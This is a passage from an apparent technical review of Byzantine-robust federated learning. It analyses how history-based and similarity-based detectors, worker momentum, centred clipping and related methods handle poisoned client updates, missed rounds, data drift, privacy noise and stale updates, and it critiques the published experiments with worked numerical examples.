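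That is surprisingly high for updates distorted by random noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned the statistical pattern of the noise. VERT's compression may be a simpler explanation. It reduces each update to 128 or 256 numbers with a softmax function, whose outputs are all positive, so two compressed updates can't point in opposite directions. If the numbers in each compressed update are all about equal, the similarity will be near 1 whatever the original updates were. The gap between honest and malicious clients is still real, but the figure of 0.86 is weak evidence of how predictable the attackers were.

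### Detection with a malicious majority

Gabrielli and colleagues claim that FLANDERS works even when malicious clients far outnumber honest ones. In their main tests, all 100 clients took part in each of 50 rounds, with non-IID data. The table shows the share of malicious clients that FLANDERS caught.

| Dataset | 20% malicious, OPT | 20% malicious, other three attacks | 80% malicious, all four attacks |
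|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Precision equals recall in all these results, which happens when a detector flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers. This suggests that the researchers set $k$ to the number of honest clients. If so, the results show how well FLANDERS ranks clients when the server already knows how many to remove. A server that expected 80 attackers when there were only 20 would remove at least 60 of the 80 honest clients. Gabrielli and colleagues say that FLANDERS doesn't need to know the number of attackers, and they describe an alternative that uses a score threshold, but they don't seem to have used it for these results.

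FLDetector's precision and recall are also equal, so it seems to have used the same quota instead of its own clustering step. When 80% of clients are malicious, it scores about 80%, which is what flagging 80 clients at random would achieve.

Unlike most defences, FLANDERS did worse against OPT when there were fewer attackers. On MNIST with 20% malicious clients, only about 3 of the 20 clients it flagged and excluded in a round were attackers, while random flagging would have caught 4. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that OPT makes much larger changes when it controls most of the clients, because its design wrongly assumes that the server will then accept them. In a smaller test on MNIST with 30% malicious clients, the average anomaly scores under OPT were 0.54 for honest clients and 0.64 for malicious ones.

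Under Gaussian noise, the same test gave scores of 1.2 for benign clients and 211 for malicious ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 in each of 500 parameters has a length of about 224, so it accounts for nearly all of the malicious score. A limit on the length of updates would have caught the malicious clients without using their history.

With 80% malicious clients, applying FLANDERS before plain averaging raised the final model's accuracy from 11–21% to 75–84% on MNIST and from 10–11% to 32–33% on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum, which normally fails when most clients are malicious, reached 87–90% on MNIST after FLANDERS had filtered the clients.

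A majority of attackers is hardest to handle at the start, when the server has no history to forecast from. For the first round, Gabrielli and colleagues recommend a robust rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean, but those rules need an honest majority. If most clients send poisoned models from the beginning, the history itself may be poisoned. The paper's description of the experiments says the attack starts in round 1, but the caption to its MNIST accuracy curves says round 3. Starting in round 3 would give the server two clean rounds, just enough to fill its forecasting window.

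VERT also depends on a suitable quota of clients to keep. In its tests with 80% malicious clients, the server chose 80 clients, of which 16 were honest on average, and kept 15. With 90% malicious clients, it chose 90, of which 9 were honest on average, and kept 8. With Gaussian noise on MNIST, averaging the clients that VERT kept gave 58% accuracy in the first setting and 81% in the second. No version of VERT exceeded 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any of the four attacks.

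FLANDERS can even reduce accuracy if the attackers know which parameters the server has sampled. Gabrielli and colleagues tested this with 20 clients, 5 of them malicious. Plain averaging reached 78% accuracy on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. Adding FLANDERS lowered these to 65% and 10%, and the CIFAR-10 result was no better than guessing. The malicious models matched the forecasts more closely than the honest ones did, so the server removed honest clients. The researchers consider it unrealistic for attackers to know this much. When the attackers had to guess the parameters, FLANDERS lowered plain averaging's accuracy on MNIST by two points and raised Multi-Krum's by three.

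### Absent clients and newly corrupted ones

The standard form of FLANDERS uses only the previous round, so it has no forecast for a client that missed that round. The server uses the current global model as the forecast instead, so the client's score is the distance from that model to its new one, which is the length of its update. An attacker who makes a small change therefore gets a good score, and an honest client gets a bad one if its unusual data moves the model a long way.

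The server also ranks these newcomers in the same list as clients with a real forecast. Suppose there are ten honest clients, eight with forecasts that miss by about 1 and two newcomers whose updates have a length of 2. A server that keeps eight clients will remove both newcomers. This problem didn't arise in the main tests, where every client took part in every round, but it would be common elsewhere. If the server draws a tenth of the clients at random each round, about 90% of them will have missed the previous round. Gabrielli and colleagues accept that with very many clients FLANDERS becomes a heuristic similar to Multi-Krum, and they recommend it mainly for federations of institutions.

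Where a client's past updates are missing, VERT uses the last global update instead, so it forecasts what a typical client would send. An honest client with rare data will probably match that forecast less closely than it would match one based on its own past updates.

The tests of FLANDERS also redrew the malicious clients at random in every round, because an attacker may take over an honest client at any time. With 20% of clients malicious, about 80% of the attackers in any round had been honest in the round before. The design suggests that these attackers were probably easier to detect than clients that had been malicious all along, since their poisoned models differed from their earlier honest ones. The replacement of flagged models complicates this inference. When the server correctly flags a client, it records a clean model in place of the poisoned one, so the client's next poisoned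 model also differs from its recorded history. With 80% malicious, FLANDERS caught every attacker, even though only a fifth of them had been honest in the round before.

Redrawing the set of malicious clients each round also makes FLDetector's ten-round average ineffective, because when 20% of clients are malicious, every client poisons about two rounds in ten. A real attacker who had taken over a device would have little reason to give up control after one round.

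### Separating attackers from clients with poor data

An honest client can look malicious because its data is bad, as when a cheap camera takes blurred pictures. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, call such clients unreliable. They want the server to keep them, since a poor camera may still capture things that no other client has seen. Their method, MUD-HoG, keeps two summaries of each client's updates before round $t$:

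$$\text{short}_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{r=t-3}^{t-1} g_i^r, \qquad \text{long}_i = \sum_{r=1}^{t-1} g_i^r$$

The short average smooths out the randomness of single rounds. The long sum, which FoolsGold also stores, reveals a weak but steady bias in one direction. If a client's updates differ from the others' by 0.2 in every round and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the noise hides the difference in any one round. After 36 rounds, the summed difference is 7.2, while the standard deviation of the summed noise is only 6.

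The server then sorts the clients in four steps:

1. It takes the median of the short averages and flags any client whose short average has a negative cosine similarity with it. These should be clients that reverse their updates.
2. It clusters the remaining short averages. The smaller group should contain both unreliable clients and attackers that add noise. The server looks for the largest gap in their Euclidean distances from the median of the larger group, and flags those beyond it as attackers.
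3. It splits the remaining clients into two groups by their long sums and flags the smaller group as targeted attackers.
4. It looks for the largest gap in cosine similarity between the remaining short averages and their median. It labels the clients on the far side unreliable and, in the experiments, halves their weight.

MUD-HoG computes the two summaries from a client's own past updates, but it makes every decision by comparing them with a median or a cluster of other clients. It is therefore mainly a similarity-based detector that uses history. It never flags a client for departing from its own past updates, and the averaging can even hide a sudden change. If a client with steady updates begins to reverse them, its three-round average still points in the honest direction after the first poisoned round and turns only after the second. The server also waits for two detections in a row before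 it makes a firm decision. This delay matters less in the setting Gupta and colleagues consider, because they assume that attackers poison every round.

The experiments ran for 40 rounds with 40 clients that held non-IID data. Half of each unreliable client's images were blurred, and the client trained on 30% of its data. As the share of malicious clients rose from 12.5% to 47.5%, the method's accuracy fell by about half a point on MNIST and by 0.7 to 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST. The geometric median lost 9 to 13 points. The method's advantage over the strongest rival was much smaller, at most 1.3 points over Multi-Krum on MNIST and 1.5 over the median on Fashion-MNIST.

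With 27.5% malicious clients, MUD-HoG identified the attackers and the unreliable clients between rounds 4 and 6, and the reported rates imply that it kept identifying all of them in every later round. Those rates don't count honest clients that it flagged by mistake. Step 3 always produces two groups, so the smaller one won't be empty even when there are no targeted attackers. Every published test included at least three targeted attackers. Without such attackers, the server would probably exclude the honest clients whose data differed most consistently from the rest. The long sum would make these clients stand out more as training went on, as it does with attackers.

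### Following each client's loss

FL-LTD, a method from January 2026, doesn't examine the updates at all. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, each client reports its average training loss $\ell_i^t$, and the server computes the relative change since the last round:

$$\Delta_i^t = \frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1}}$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 gives 0.25. The server flags a client if this number exceeds an upper threshold. It also flags a client if the number falls below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, since the client may not really be training. A flagged client keeps a reduced weight for a set number of rounds, then regains its full weight if nothing else looks wrong.

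This method relies more on a client's own past than the others here, because no other client's report enters the score. Other clients still affect the score through the global model. If an attacker damages that model, honest clients' losses may jump, and the server may flag those clients. If the server reduces the weights of four honest clients to 0.2 each while the attacker, whose reports look steady, keeps a weight of 1, the attacker has 56% of the total weight. Relative changes also become misleading late in training, because a rise in loss from 0.02 to 0.03 counts the same as one from 0.8 to 1.2. The method exempts clients with low losses from the stagnation test but not from the spike test.

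A more basic weakness is that the client reports its own loss and the server can't check it, so a client that sent a poisoned update with an ordinary-looking loss would pass the check. The published test had five clients, one of them malicious, and ran for 20 rounds on non-IID MNIST data. FL-LTD reached 84% accuracy and FedAvg 41%. The malicious client attacked by misreporting its loss, but FedAvg doesn't use reported losses, so false reports alone can't explain FedAvg's low accuracy. The client's updates may have been harmful too, although the paper describes the attack as one that doesn't directly modify gradients.

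## What memory of past rounds adds and what it requires

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in *Learning from History* that a server needs a record of past rounds to defend against attackers who alter their updates so slightly that the changes look like the ordinary noise of training. No check of a single round can recognise these changes, but they all push the model the same way, so their effect builds up over time.

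### How a small bias builds up

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise that random batches add to honest updates, and $\delta$ the share of malicious clients. According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024), attackers can hide a bias of about $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$ in this noise, even if the server uses a robust aggregation rule.

Suppose the loss is $\mu w^2/2$, so its curvature is $\mu$, its gradient is $\mu w$ and the best model is $w = 0$. With a constant bias of $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$ in the combined update, the model settles where the true gradient cancels the bias, at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}/\mu$ from the best model. The loss there is too high by

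$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\delta}}{\mu}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\sigma^2}{2\mu}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 and 10% of clients are malicious, the excess is 0.05 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 0.1. A flatter loss has a weaker gradient to oppose the bias, so the model drifts further. Longer training averages out the noise from honest clients but does not remove this error.

### A limit on methods that ignore who sent what

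The theorem covers every method whose output would stay the same if the client labels were shuffled separately in each round. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all qualify because they use only the current round's updates and ignore the labels. Some methods that keep records also qualify, such as averaging the server's combined updates over many rounds, because shuffling the labels wouldn't change that average. A method falls outside the theorem only if it links each client's updates across rounds.

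For any method without such links, there is a strongly convex loss (one whose curvature is at least $\mu$ everywhere) on which the model $w_t$ after $t$ rounds has an expected error of

$$\mathbb{E}[f(w_t)] - f(w^*) \geq \Omega\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

where $w^*$ is the best model and $\Omega$ means "at least some fixed multiple of". The number of malicious clients has to be at least $4(1 + \ln t)$, which is 23 for 100 rounds.

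The proof constructs two situations that the server can't tell apart. Take 120 clients, 100 rounds, and $\sigma$ and $\mu$ both equal to 1. In the first situation, every client is honest. A client usually sends the gradient $w$, but in one round out of 30, on average, it draws a rare batch and sends $w - 5.48$. The average gradient is $w - 0.18$, so the best model is $w = 0.18$.

In the second situation, 24 clients are malicious. The honest clients always send $w$, so the best model is 0. The attackers imitate the rare batches by sending $w - 5.48$ as often as it would have occurred by chance, about four times per round. Without labels, the server receives the same collection of numbers in both situations, so its answer must be wrong in at least one of them. The best compromise is 0.09, which gives an excess loss of 0.004 in both situations. This loss is small because the constant in the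 proof is small, but adding rounds or clients would not remove it.

With labels, the two situations are easy to distinguish. In the first, each of the 120 clients sends the rare value about three times in 100 rounds. In the second, the 24 attackers each send it about 17 times and the other 96 clients never do.

The theorem bounds the error of the trained model. It gives no false positive rate and doesn't guarantee that a method with memory will identify the attackers. It also assumes IID data, and its bound shrinks if clients use larger batches, which reduce $\sigma^2$. But Dorfman and colleagues calculate that relying on larger batches alone would require the batch size to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, each client would then compute a million gradients over 1,000 rounds instead of a thousand.

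### Averaging each client's updates over time

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy called worker momentum, "worker" being another word for client. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much past rounds count in the average. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ of its original value, but it does not cancel a constant bias. The table shows this for a bias of half a standard deviation.

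| Weight on the past | Noise that remains | Bias relative to noise | Rounds until 90% of the bias shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 7.1 | 230 |

With a momentum weight of 0.9, a bias that was well inside the honest range is now at 2.2 standard deviations. A malicious client doesn't have to send a genuine running average, but to stay as well hidden as before, it would have to cut the bias to 0.23 of its former size. Momentum therefore limits the damage even if the server never flags anyone.

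The server still judges the running averages by comparing them with one another, using a rule such as Krum or the median. Unlike FLDetector, it does not check whether a client has departed from its own past. The history only makes the honest vectors less noisy before they are compared.

Momentum has a cost, because the older gradients in the average belong to earlier versions of the model. The proof handles this by tying the weight on the newest gradient, $1-\beta$, to the learning rate, so that the model moves little during the period being averaged. Under these conditions the squared length of the gradient, averaged over $T$ rounds, shrinks roughly as

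$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}$$

The error now approaches zero as training continues, but more slowly than without attackers. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the server needs about 11 times as many rounds to reach the same error bound.

### Centred clipping

The same paper introduced centred clipping, the rule that shortens distant updates instead of rejecting them. The starting estimate $v$ is normally the combined vector from the previous round, and the server computes

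$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

In one step of centred clipping, a client can move the result by at most $\tau/n$, so five attackers among 25 clients can move it by at most $0.2\tau$. The starting vector contains information from earlier rounds but isn't linked to any client, so the theorem still applies to centred clipping without momentum.

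Karimireddy and colleagues tested centred clipping and momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and IID data. Five clients (20%) were malicious in most tests, and 11 (44%) in one. Without momentum, every robust rule they tried, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy to a small-bias attack. Momentum generally helped all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

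Both shares exceed the 10% limit in the proof for centred clipping. The guarantee is also loose. The constant in the error bound is 4,000, so with 10% malicious clients, the squared error could be 400 times the bound on the squared distance between two honest vectors. The researchers didn't try to find the smallest constant, so the experiments are better evidence of how well the method works.

Because centred clipping is a kind of average, it also suits differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any single record. Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *DP-BREM*, illustrate this with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Changing the 5 to a 4 moves the median by 1 but the average by only 0.2, so a median needs more noise to hide the change. They add the noise once, to the combined momentum, because if every client added noise to its own gradients, the total noise would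 be larger and the honest vectors would scatter more. A second version uses secure aggregation with checks on what clients submit, so that the server doesn't have to see individual updates.

### Running totals that lead to exclusion

Earlier methods with similar guarantees used history to remove clients. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) has the server keep the average of each client's gradients over all rounds. After $T$ rounds, honest averages should lie within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the average true gradient. The server doesn't know the true gradient, so it instead uses the average of a client that lies close to most others, and permanently removes clients whose averages are too far from it. A second check tracks how each client's gradients line up with the model's movement since the start, and attackers who pass both checks can do only negligible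 harm.

For convex losses, the number of rounds needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n} + \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The last term is due to the attackers, and Alistarh and colleagues proved that no method can avoid it. With 100 clients, it equals the second term if 10% of them are malicious and is four times as large if 20% are.

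*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. Its method, SafeguardSGD, adds up each client's gradients over a short and a long window and excludes any client whose total is too far from a median-like total. As in MUD-HoG's long sums, a steady bias outgrows the noise. One experiment used a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, which adds up to 30 standard deviations over 100 rounds, while the noise adds up to about 10.

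The table gives the final accuracy in tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them malicious. Training on the honest clients alone reached 91.7%.

| What the attackers sent | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median | Krum (three attackers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small bias within the honest range | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 22.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 70.9% |
| Gradients from wrong labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
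| Outdated gradients | 91.4% | 29.4% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Reversed gradients kept below SafeguardSGD's thresholds | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 28.7% |

SafeguardSGD caught all four attackers when they sent a small bias or reversed gradients. It caught none when they used wrong labels or outdated gradients, but including them barely reduced the model's accuracy. It also caught none in the fifth attack, which lowered accuracy by about two points. That attack did more damage on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 60%, compared with 66% to 69% under the other four.

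To set the thresholds, the researchers had to run the task in advance on an honest client, but a real server may not know which clients are honest. Both sets of proofs also assume that the noise in a gradient never exceeds a fixed size. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this rules out even normally distributed noise, although Allen-Zhu and colleagues say their results extend to noise whose large values are sufficiently rare. Permanent exclusion is harder to defend, because an honest client that the server removes by mistake never returns. SafeguardSGD can readmit everyone at regular intervals, but the results then depend on the length of the interval.

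### History can't explain a lasting difference

Averaging over time reduces the noise in one client's updates, but not the effect of lasting differences between clients' data. Suppose 80 of 100 clients always send $w$ and the other 20 always send $w - 1$. The best model is 0.2 if all of them are honest and 0 if the 20 are malicious. Every client sends the same updates in both cases, so the server can't tell whether the 20 are malicious, even with a complete record of who sent each update.

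Karimireddy and colleagues generalise this argument in their paper on bucketing. Let $\zeta^2$ be the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean. For any method, with or without memory, there is a problem on which its error is at least of order $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit of the same order for attackers who can only tamper with their data and must then train as prescribed. Worker momentum with the trimmed mean reaches that limit, up to a constant, even against attackers who can send any update. So in the worst case, data poisoning alone leaves an error of the same order as arbitrary updates do.

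The limit may not apply to a large model that can fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all approach zero, and attackers stand out more towards the end of training. The proof requires the typical difference between clients' gradients to be less than $1/\sqrt{60c\delta}$ times the length of the average gradient, where $c$ is the constant in the aggregation rule's error bound and $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. With 10% malicious clients and $c = 1$, the threshold is 41%. With the constant of 4,000 proved for centred clipping, it is 0.6%, which non-IID clients would rarely meet.

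In experiments on non-IID MNIST data, momentum alone wasn't enough against small-bias attacks, so Karimireddy and colleagues had to combine it with bucketing. Bucketing in pairs also raised accuracy against attackers who copy an honest client, from 37% to 53% for Krum and from 79% to 91% for the geometric median. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) uses two layers of momentum but still describes telling honest from malicious clients as infeasible when clients' data can differ without limit.

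### Attackers who move from client to client

All these guarantees for memory assume that the same clients are malicious in every round. If different clients can be malicious in each round, labels no longer help, and the lower bound in *Learning from History* applies to every method. The paper suggests registering all participants in advance. This stops attackers from rejoining under new names, but not from taking over a registered device.

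Dorfman and colleagues show how momentum can fail with far fewer changes in which client is malicious. Their example has three clients, only one of which is malicious at any time. With a weight of 0.99 on the past, a client that has behaved honestly for 67 rounds after an attack still carries 51% of the bias in its running average. If the attacker moves to the next client every 33 rounds, all three averages stay biased in the same direction. The server can't find the bias by comparing them, even though two of the three clients are honest in every round. Such an attack needs only about $\sqrt{T}$ changes in $T$ rounds.

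Methods with a longer memory take longer to recover from a change. The table, based on a comparison by Dorfman and colleagues, ignores constants and minor factors.

| Method | Length of history | In a run of 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alistarh and colleagues' method | $T$ | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | $T^{5/8}$ | 316 |
| Worker momentum | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 |
| DynaBRO | $\log_2 T$ | 13 |

DynaBRO, their own method, collects the history it needs within a single round. The server draws a random number $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each client computes $2^J$ gradients from the same global model. The server applies a robust rule to the clients' first gradients, to their averages over $2^{J-1}$ gradients and to their averages over all $2^J$, and combines the three results:

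$$g = \hat{g}^{\,0} + 2^J\left(\hat{g}^{\,J} - \hat{g}^{\,J-1}\right)$$

Large values of $J$ are rare, and the factor $2^J$ compensates for that. On average, the result equals what the server would get from batches of roughly $T$ gradients, but in a run of 1,000 rounds a client computes at most about 16 gradients per round on average. The server uses $\hat{g}^{\,0}$ alone if $2^J$ exceeds $T$, or if $\hat{g}^{\,J}$ and $\hat{g}^{\,J-1}$ differ by more than noise in honest clients' gradients explains.

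Attackers can change between rounds without harming this method. Changes partway through a round do harm it, but if they affect no more than about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, the error still shrinks almost as fast as with fixed attackers. The proof assumes IID data and bounded noise.

In tests on MNIST, 8 of 17 clients were malicious and reversed their gradients. Momentum with a weight of 0.99 failed when the attackers changed every 100 rounds, while a weight of 0.9 still worked well when they changed every 20 rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable at every rate of change tested. On CIFAR-10, momentum did slightly better in the mildest of three settings, and DynaBRO did much better in the other two. These tests left out the check on the difference between $\hat{g}^{\,J}$ and $\hat{g}^{\,J-1}$, so they don't measure how well that check works.

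*Bant* (2025) allows the attackers to change in every round and requires only one honest client. But the server needs a small trial dataset, which may be public or synthetic, to test the updates on.

### Clients that miss rounds

Momentum doesn't protect a round in which attackers happen to outnumber the honest clients drawn. Maric and Abbas set a minimum number of clients per round and also propose holding updates in a buffer until enough have arrived.

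In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025), the server instead stores the last running average from every client and applies the robust rule to all of them, including those from absent clients. Attackers who are a minority of all clients then remain a minority in every round. The server shrinks a stored average slightly for each round the client misses. If a tenth of the clients take part in each round and a new gradient has a weight of 0.1, the average shrinks by 1% per missed round. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients and 10% participation, this method had the best accuracy, and existing methods failed.

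The method requires no extra communication, but the server must recognise each client and store an averaged vector as large as the model for each one. The stored averages must also be recent enough to approximate current gradients. A federation of hospitals could meet these conditions. In Google's keyboard training, where phones contribute only a few times in thousands of rounds, nearly all the stored averages would be hundreds of rounds old.

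## When a check against history is wrong

FLDetector relies on the assumption that an honest client's updates change only because the global model has changed. But clients also collect new data, add noise for privacy, miss rounds and report late, any of which can make an honest client look inconsistent. An attacker can also look very consistent, especially if it follows the normal training procedure on tampered data.

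### Several training steps per round

FLDetector's analysis treats each update as a single gradient, but most clients take several training steps before they report. In the one-parameter example, suppose a client with gradient $2w$ takes five steps with a local learning rate of 0.1 and sends the sum of its gradients:

$$2w\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4) \approx 6.7w$$

The sum is still proportional to $w$, so the server can predict it with a curvature of 6.7 instead of 2, and it can estimate that value from the combined updates. The extra steps also help a little. A client with gradient $3w$ now sends $8.3w$, 24% more than the others instead of 50% more. The noise also becomes smaller relative to the update, because it grows by a factor of 1.6 while the update grows by a factor of 3.4.

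When clients take different numbers of steps, a client with more data than the others can look more suspicious than one with unusual data. If every client goes through its data five times in batches of 32, a client with 32 examples takes 5 steps and a client with 128 examples takes 20. After 20 steps, a client with gradient $2w$ sends $9.9w$. If most clients take 5 steps and the model moves by 0.2, this client's prediction error is 0.63, about twice the error of the client with gradient $3w$.

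Some clients also use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's steps based on the recent size of its gradients. The resulting updates aren't proportional to the gradient, so the curvature relation may not hold even approximately.

### New data and changed habits

Suppose a phone's user takes up a new hobby, which changes the client's gradient from $2w$ to $2w - 1$ just as the model moves from 1.0 to 0.8. The server predicts an update of 1.6, but the client sends 0.6, an error of 1.0. In the next round the server bases its prediction on the new update, so the error disappears if the data stays the same.

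One such change will often go unnoticed. If each update has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, an honest client's error averages 0.34. A single error of 1.0 raises its ten-round average to 0.41, while chance alone moves that average by about 0.08. But a client whose data keeps changing is at real risk of being flagged. A phone that alternates between work messages and private ones could have an error of 1.0 in every round, more than the 0.8 of the attacker that always reverses its updates. A slow drift is less of a problem. If the client's best model shifts by 0.05 per round, that adds only 0.1 to the difference between update and prediction.

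Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FLTracer*, tested a detector on data that changes. The detector predicts certain features of each client's next update with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a system that changes over time. It allows for slow changes by adjusting, after each round, the part of the filter that describes the client's data.

The test used photographs taken from cars. Clients trained on daytime images for 200 rounds, then added dusk images and, 100 rounds later, night images. The attackers planted backdoors from round 200. Across five attacks on this dataset, FLTracer caught 97% to 100% of malicious updates and flagged 0.1% to 3.8% of honest ones.

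These results are encouraging, but every client received its dusk and night images at the same time. FLTracer judges the size of a client's change partly by comparing it with other clients' changes, so a shift that everyone shares is relatively easy to tolerate. A single driver who moved from a city to the mountains would stand out much more, and the experiment didn't include such a case. Zhang, Liu and colleagues accept that FLTracer will sacrifice honest clients whose data changes abruptly. Those clients could be excluded for more than one round, because the server adjusts the filter only for clients it considers honest and may keep judging a flagged client by its old data.

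*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) treats honest change and deliberate poisoning as the same problem, calling both "client drift". Its examples include labelling errors and medical scanners that wear out. Detecting all of these may well be useful, but they call for different responses. A hospital that has replaced its scanner, for example, is contributing useful new data, and removing that data would make the model worse for patients scanned on similar machines.

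### Noise added for privacy

Clients can add random noise to their updates so that the server learns less about their data. Each prediction error then contains the noise from two updates. In a model with a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter has a length of about 1, and the difference between two such noise vectors has a length of about 1.41. An honest client that would otherwise match its prediction now has an error of 1.41. The attacker whose error was 0.8 now has an error of $\sqrt{1.41^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.62$.

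The gap is much smaller than before, but the server may still be able to detect it. With a million parameters, the length of the noise vector hardly varies between draws, so the noise raises every client's error by nearly the same amount. Unequal noise does more harm, because a client that chose twice as much noise for stronger privacy would have an error of 2.83, far higher than the attacker's.

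Zhang and colleagues didn't test FLDetector with privacy noise, and the FLTracer experiments don't measure how such noise affects false positives. A server can avoid the problem by checking the updates first and adding the noise itself after combining them, but clients then have to trust the server with their unprotected updates.

### Clients that miss rounds

FLDetector needs each client's update from the previous round and averages its errors over ten rounds. If the server draws clients at random, the wait for this much evidence grows quickly as participation falls:

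| Clients used per round | Chance of taking part in two given consecutive rounds | Rounds needed for ten updates | Rounds needed for ten updates that each follow one from the round before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 11 |
| 10% | 1% | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

These are averages, and many clients take longer. At 10% participation, 45% of clients will have sent fewer than ten updates after 100 rounds. This delay did not occur in FLDetector's own tests because every client took part in every round.

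The server could instead predict from the client's last update, however old. The prediction error caused by a wrong curvature estimate would then grow in proportion to the model's movement since that update. In the one-parameter example, the model moves from 1.0 to about 0.21 in seven rounds. An honest client with gradient $3w$ that reported at the start and again after those seven rounds would have an error of 0.79, compared with 0.2 after a single round. That is almost the same as the error of the attacker that reported in two consecutive rounds, even though the honest client's data has not changed.

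*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a similar risk when clients check the models the server sends. A client that has missed several rounds compares the new model with a much older one and may mistake ordinary training progress for an attack.

Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, present a theorem on the failure of history-based detection when clients take part rarely. If an attacker adds a bias $b$ to updates whose noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of observations $K$ that a reliable test needs is

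$$K \geq \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, $\beta$ is the accepted rate of misses, and each $z$ is the matching point on the normal distribution. For 5% false alarms, 20% misses and a bias of half a standard deviation, the server needs 32 observations. It would have to wait about 320 rounds at 10% participation and 3,200 at 1%.

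The theorem shows that detection becomes slow, but fails only if the client leaves or training ends first. The theorem doesn't account for the growth of prediction errors while a client is absent, so it is probably too optimistic about detection by methods like FLDetector.

The experiment in the same paper gives the theorem little support. Behfar and Mortier simulated 100 clients that fine-tuned a small language model for 20 rounds, with 20%, 50% or all of them available. They compared their own method with an adapted version of FLANDERS, which had an AUC of about 0.55 at 20% availability and 0.55 to 0.6 at 50% (an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing). If absence were the main cause of these poor results, they should have improved much more as availability rose. A likelier cause is the adaptation, which measures how far recent updates lie from a common centre instead of forecasting each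 client's update from its own past.

### Updates that arrive late

In asynchronous training, the server combines updates as soon as enough have arrived, without waiting for slow clients, so some updates are based on an older version of the model. An update's staleness is the number of rounds it lags behind.

Suppose a client with gradient $2w$ sends an update of 2.0, computed at $w = 1.0$. It computes its next update, 1.6, at $w = 0.8$, but by the time that update arrives, the model has reached 0.51. A server that assumes the client used the current model predicts $2.0 - 2 \times 0.49 = 1.02$, an error of 0.58 even though its curvature estimate is perfect. The server could avoid this error by keeping old versions of the model and recording which one it sent to each client. It would then predict $2.0 - 2 \times 0.2 = 1.6$, which matches the client's update.

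*AsyncFilter* (Kang and Li, 2024) instead groups clients' updates by staleness, because plots showed that equally stale updates clustered around a common centre. The server keeps a running average for each group and gives each client a suspicious score based on its update's distance from the group's average. It then divides the scores into three clusters, rejects the updates in the highest, accepts those in the lowest and lets those in the middle contribute later. The middle cluster is meant to protect honest clients with unusual data, and in a test on Fashion-MNIST three clusters gave better accuracy than two.

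AsyncFilter is a similarity-based method because it doesn't compare a client with its own past. There is always a highest cluster for it to reject, even when there are no attackers.

Kang and Li tested AsyncFilter and FLDetector with 100 clients, non-IID data and five local passes through the data. The server combined updates once 40 had arrived and accepted updates up to 19 rounds stale. They compared both methods with FedBuff, which averages late updates without filtering them. The accuracy figures in the table come from runs without attackers. The last column covers four untargeted attacks by 20 malicious clients.

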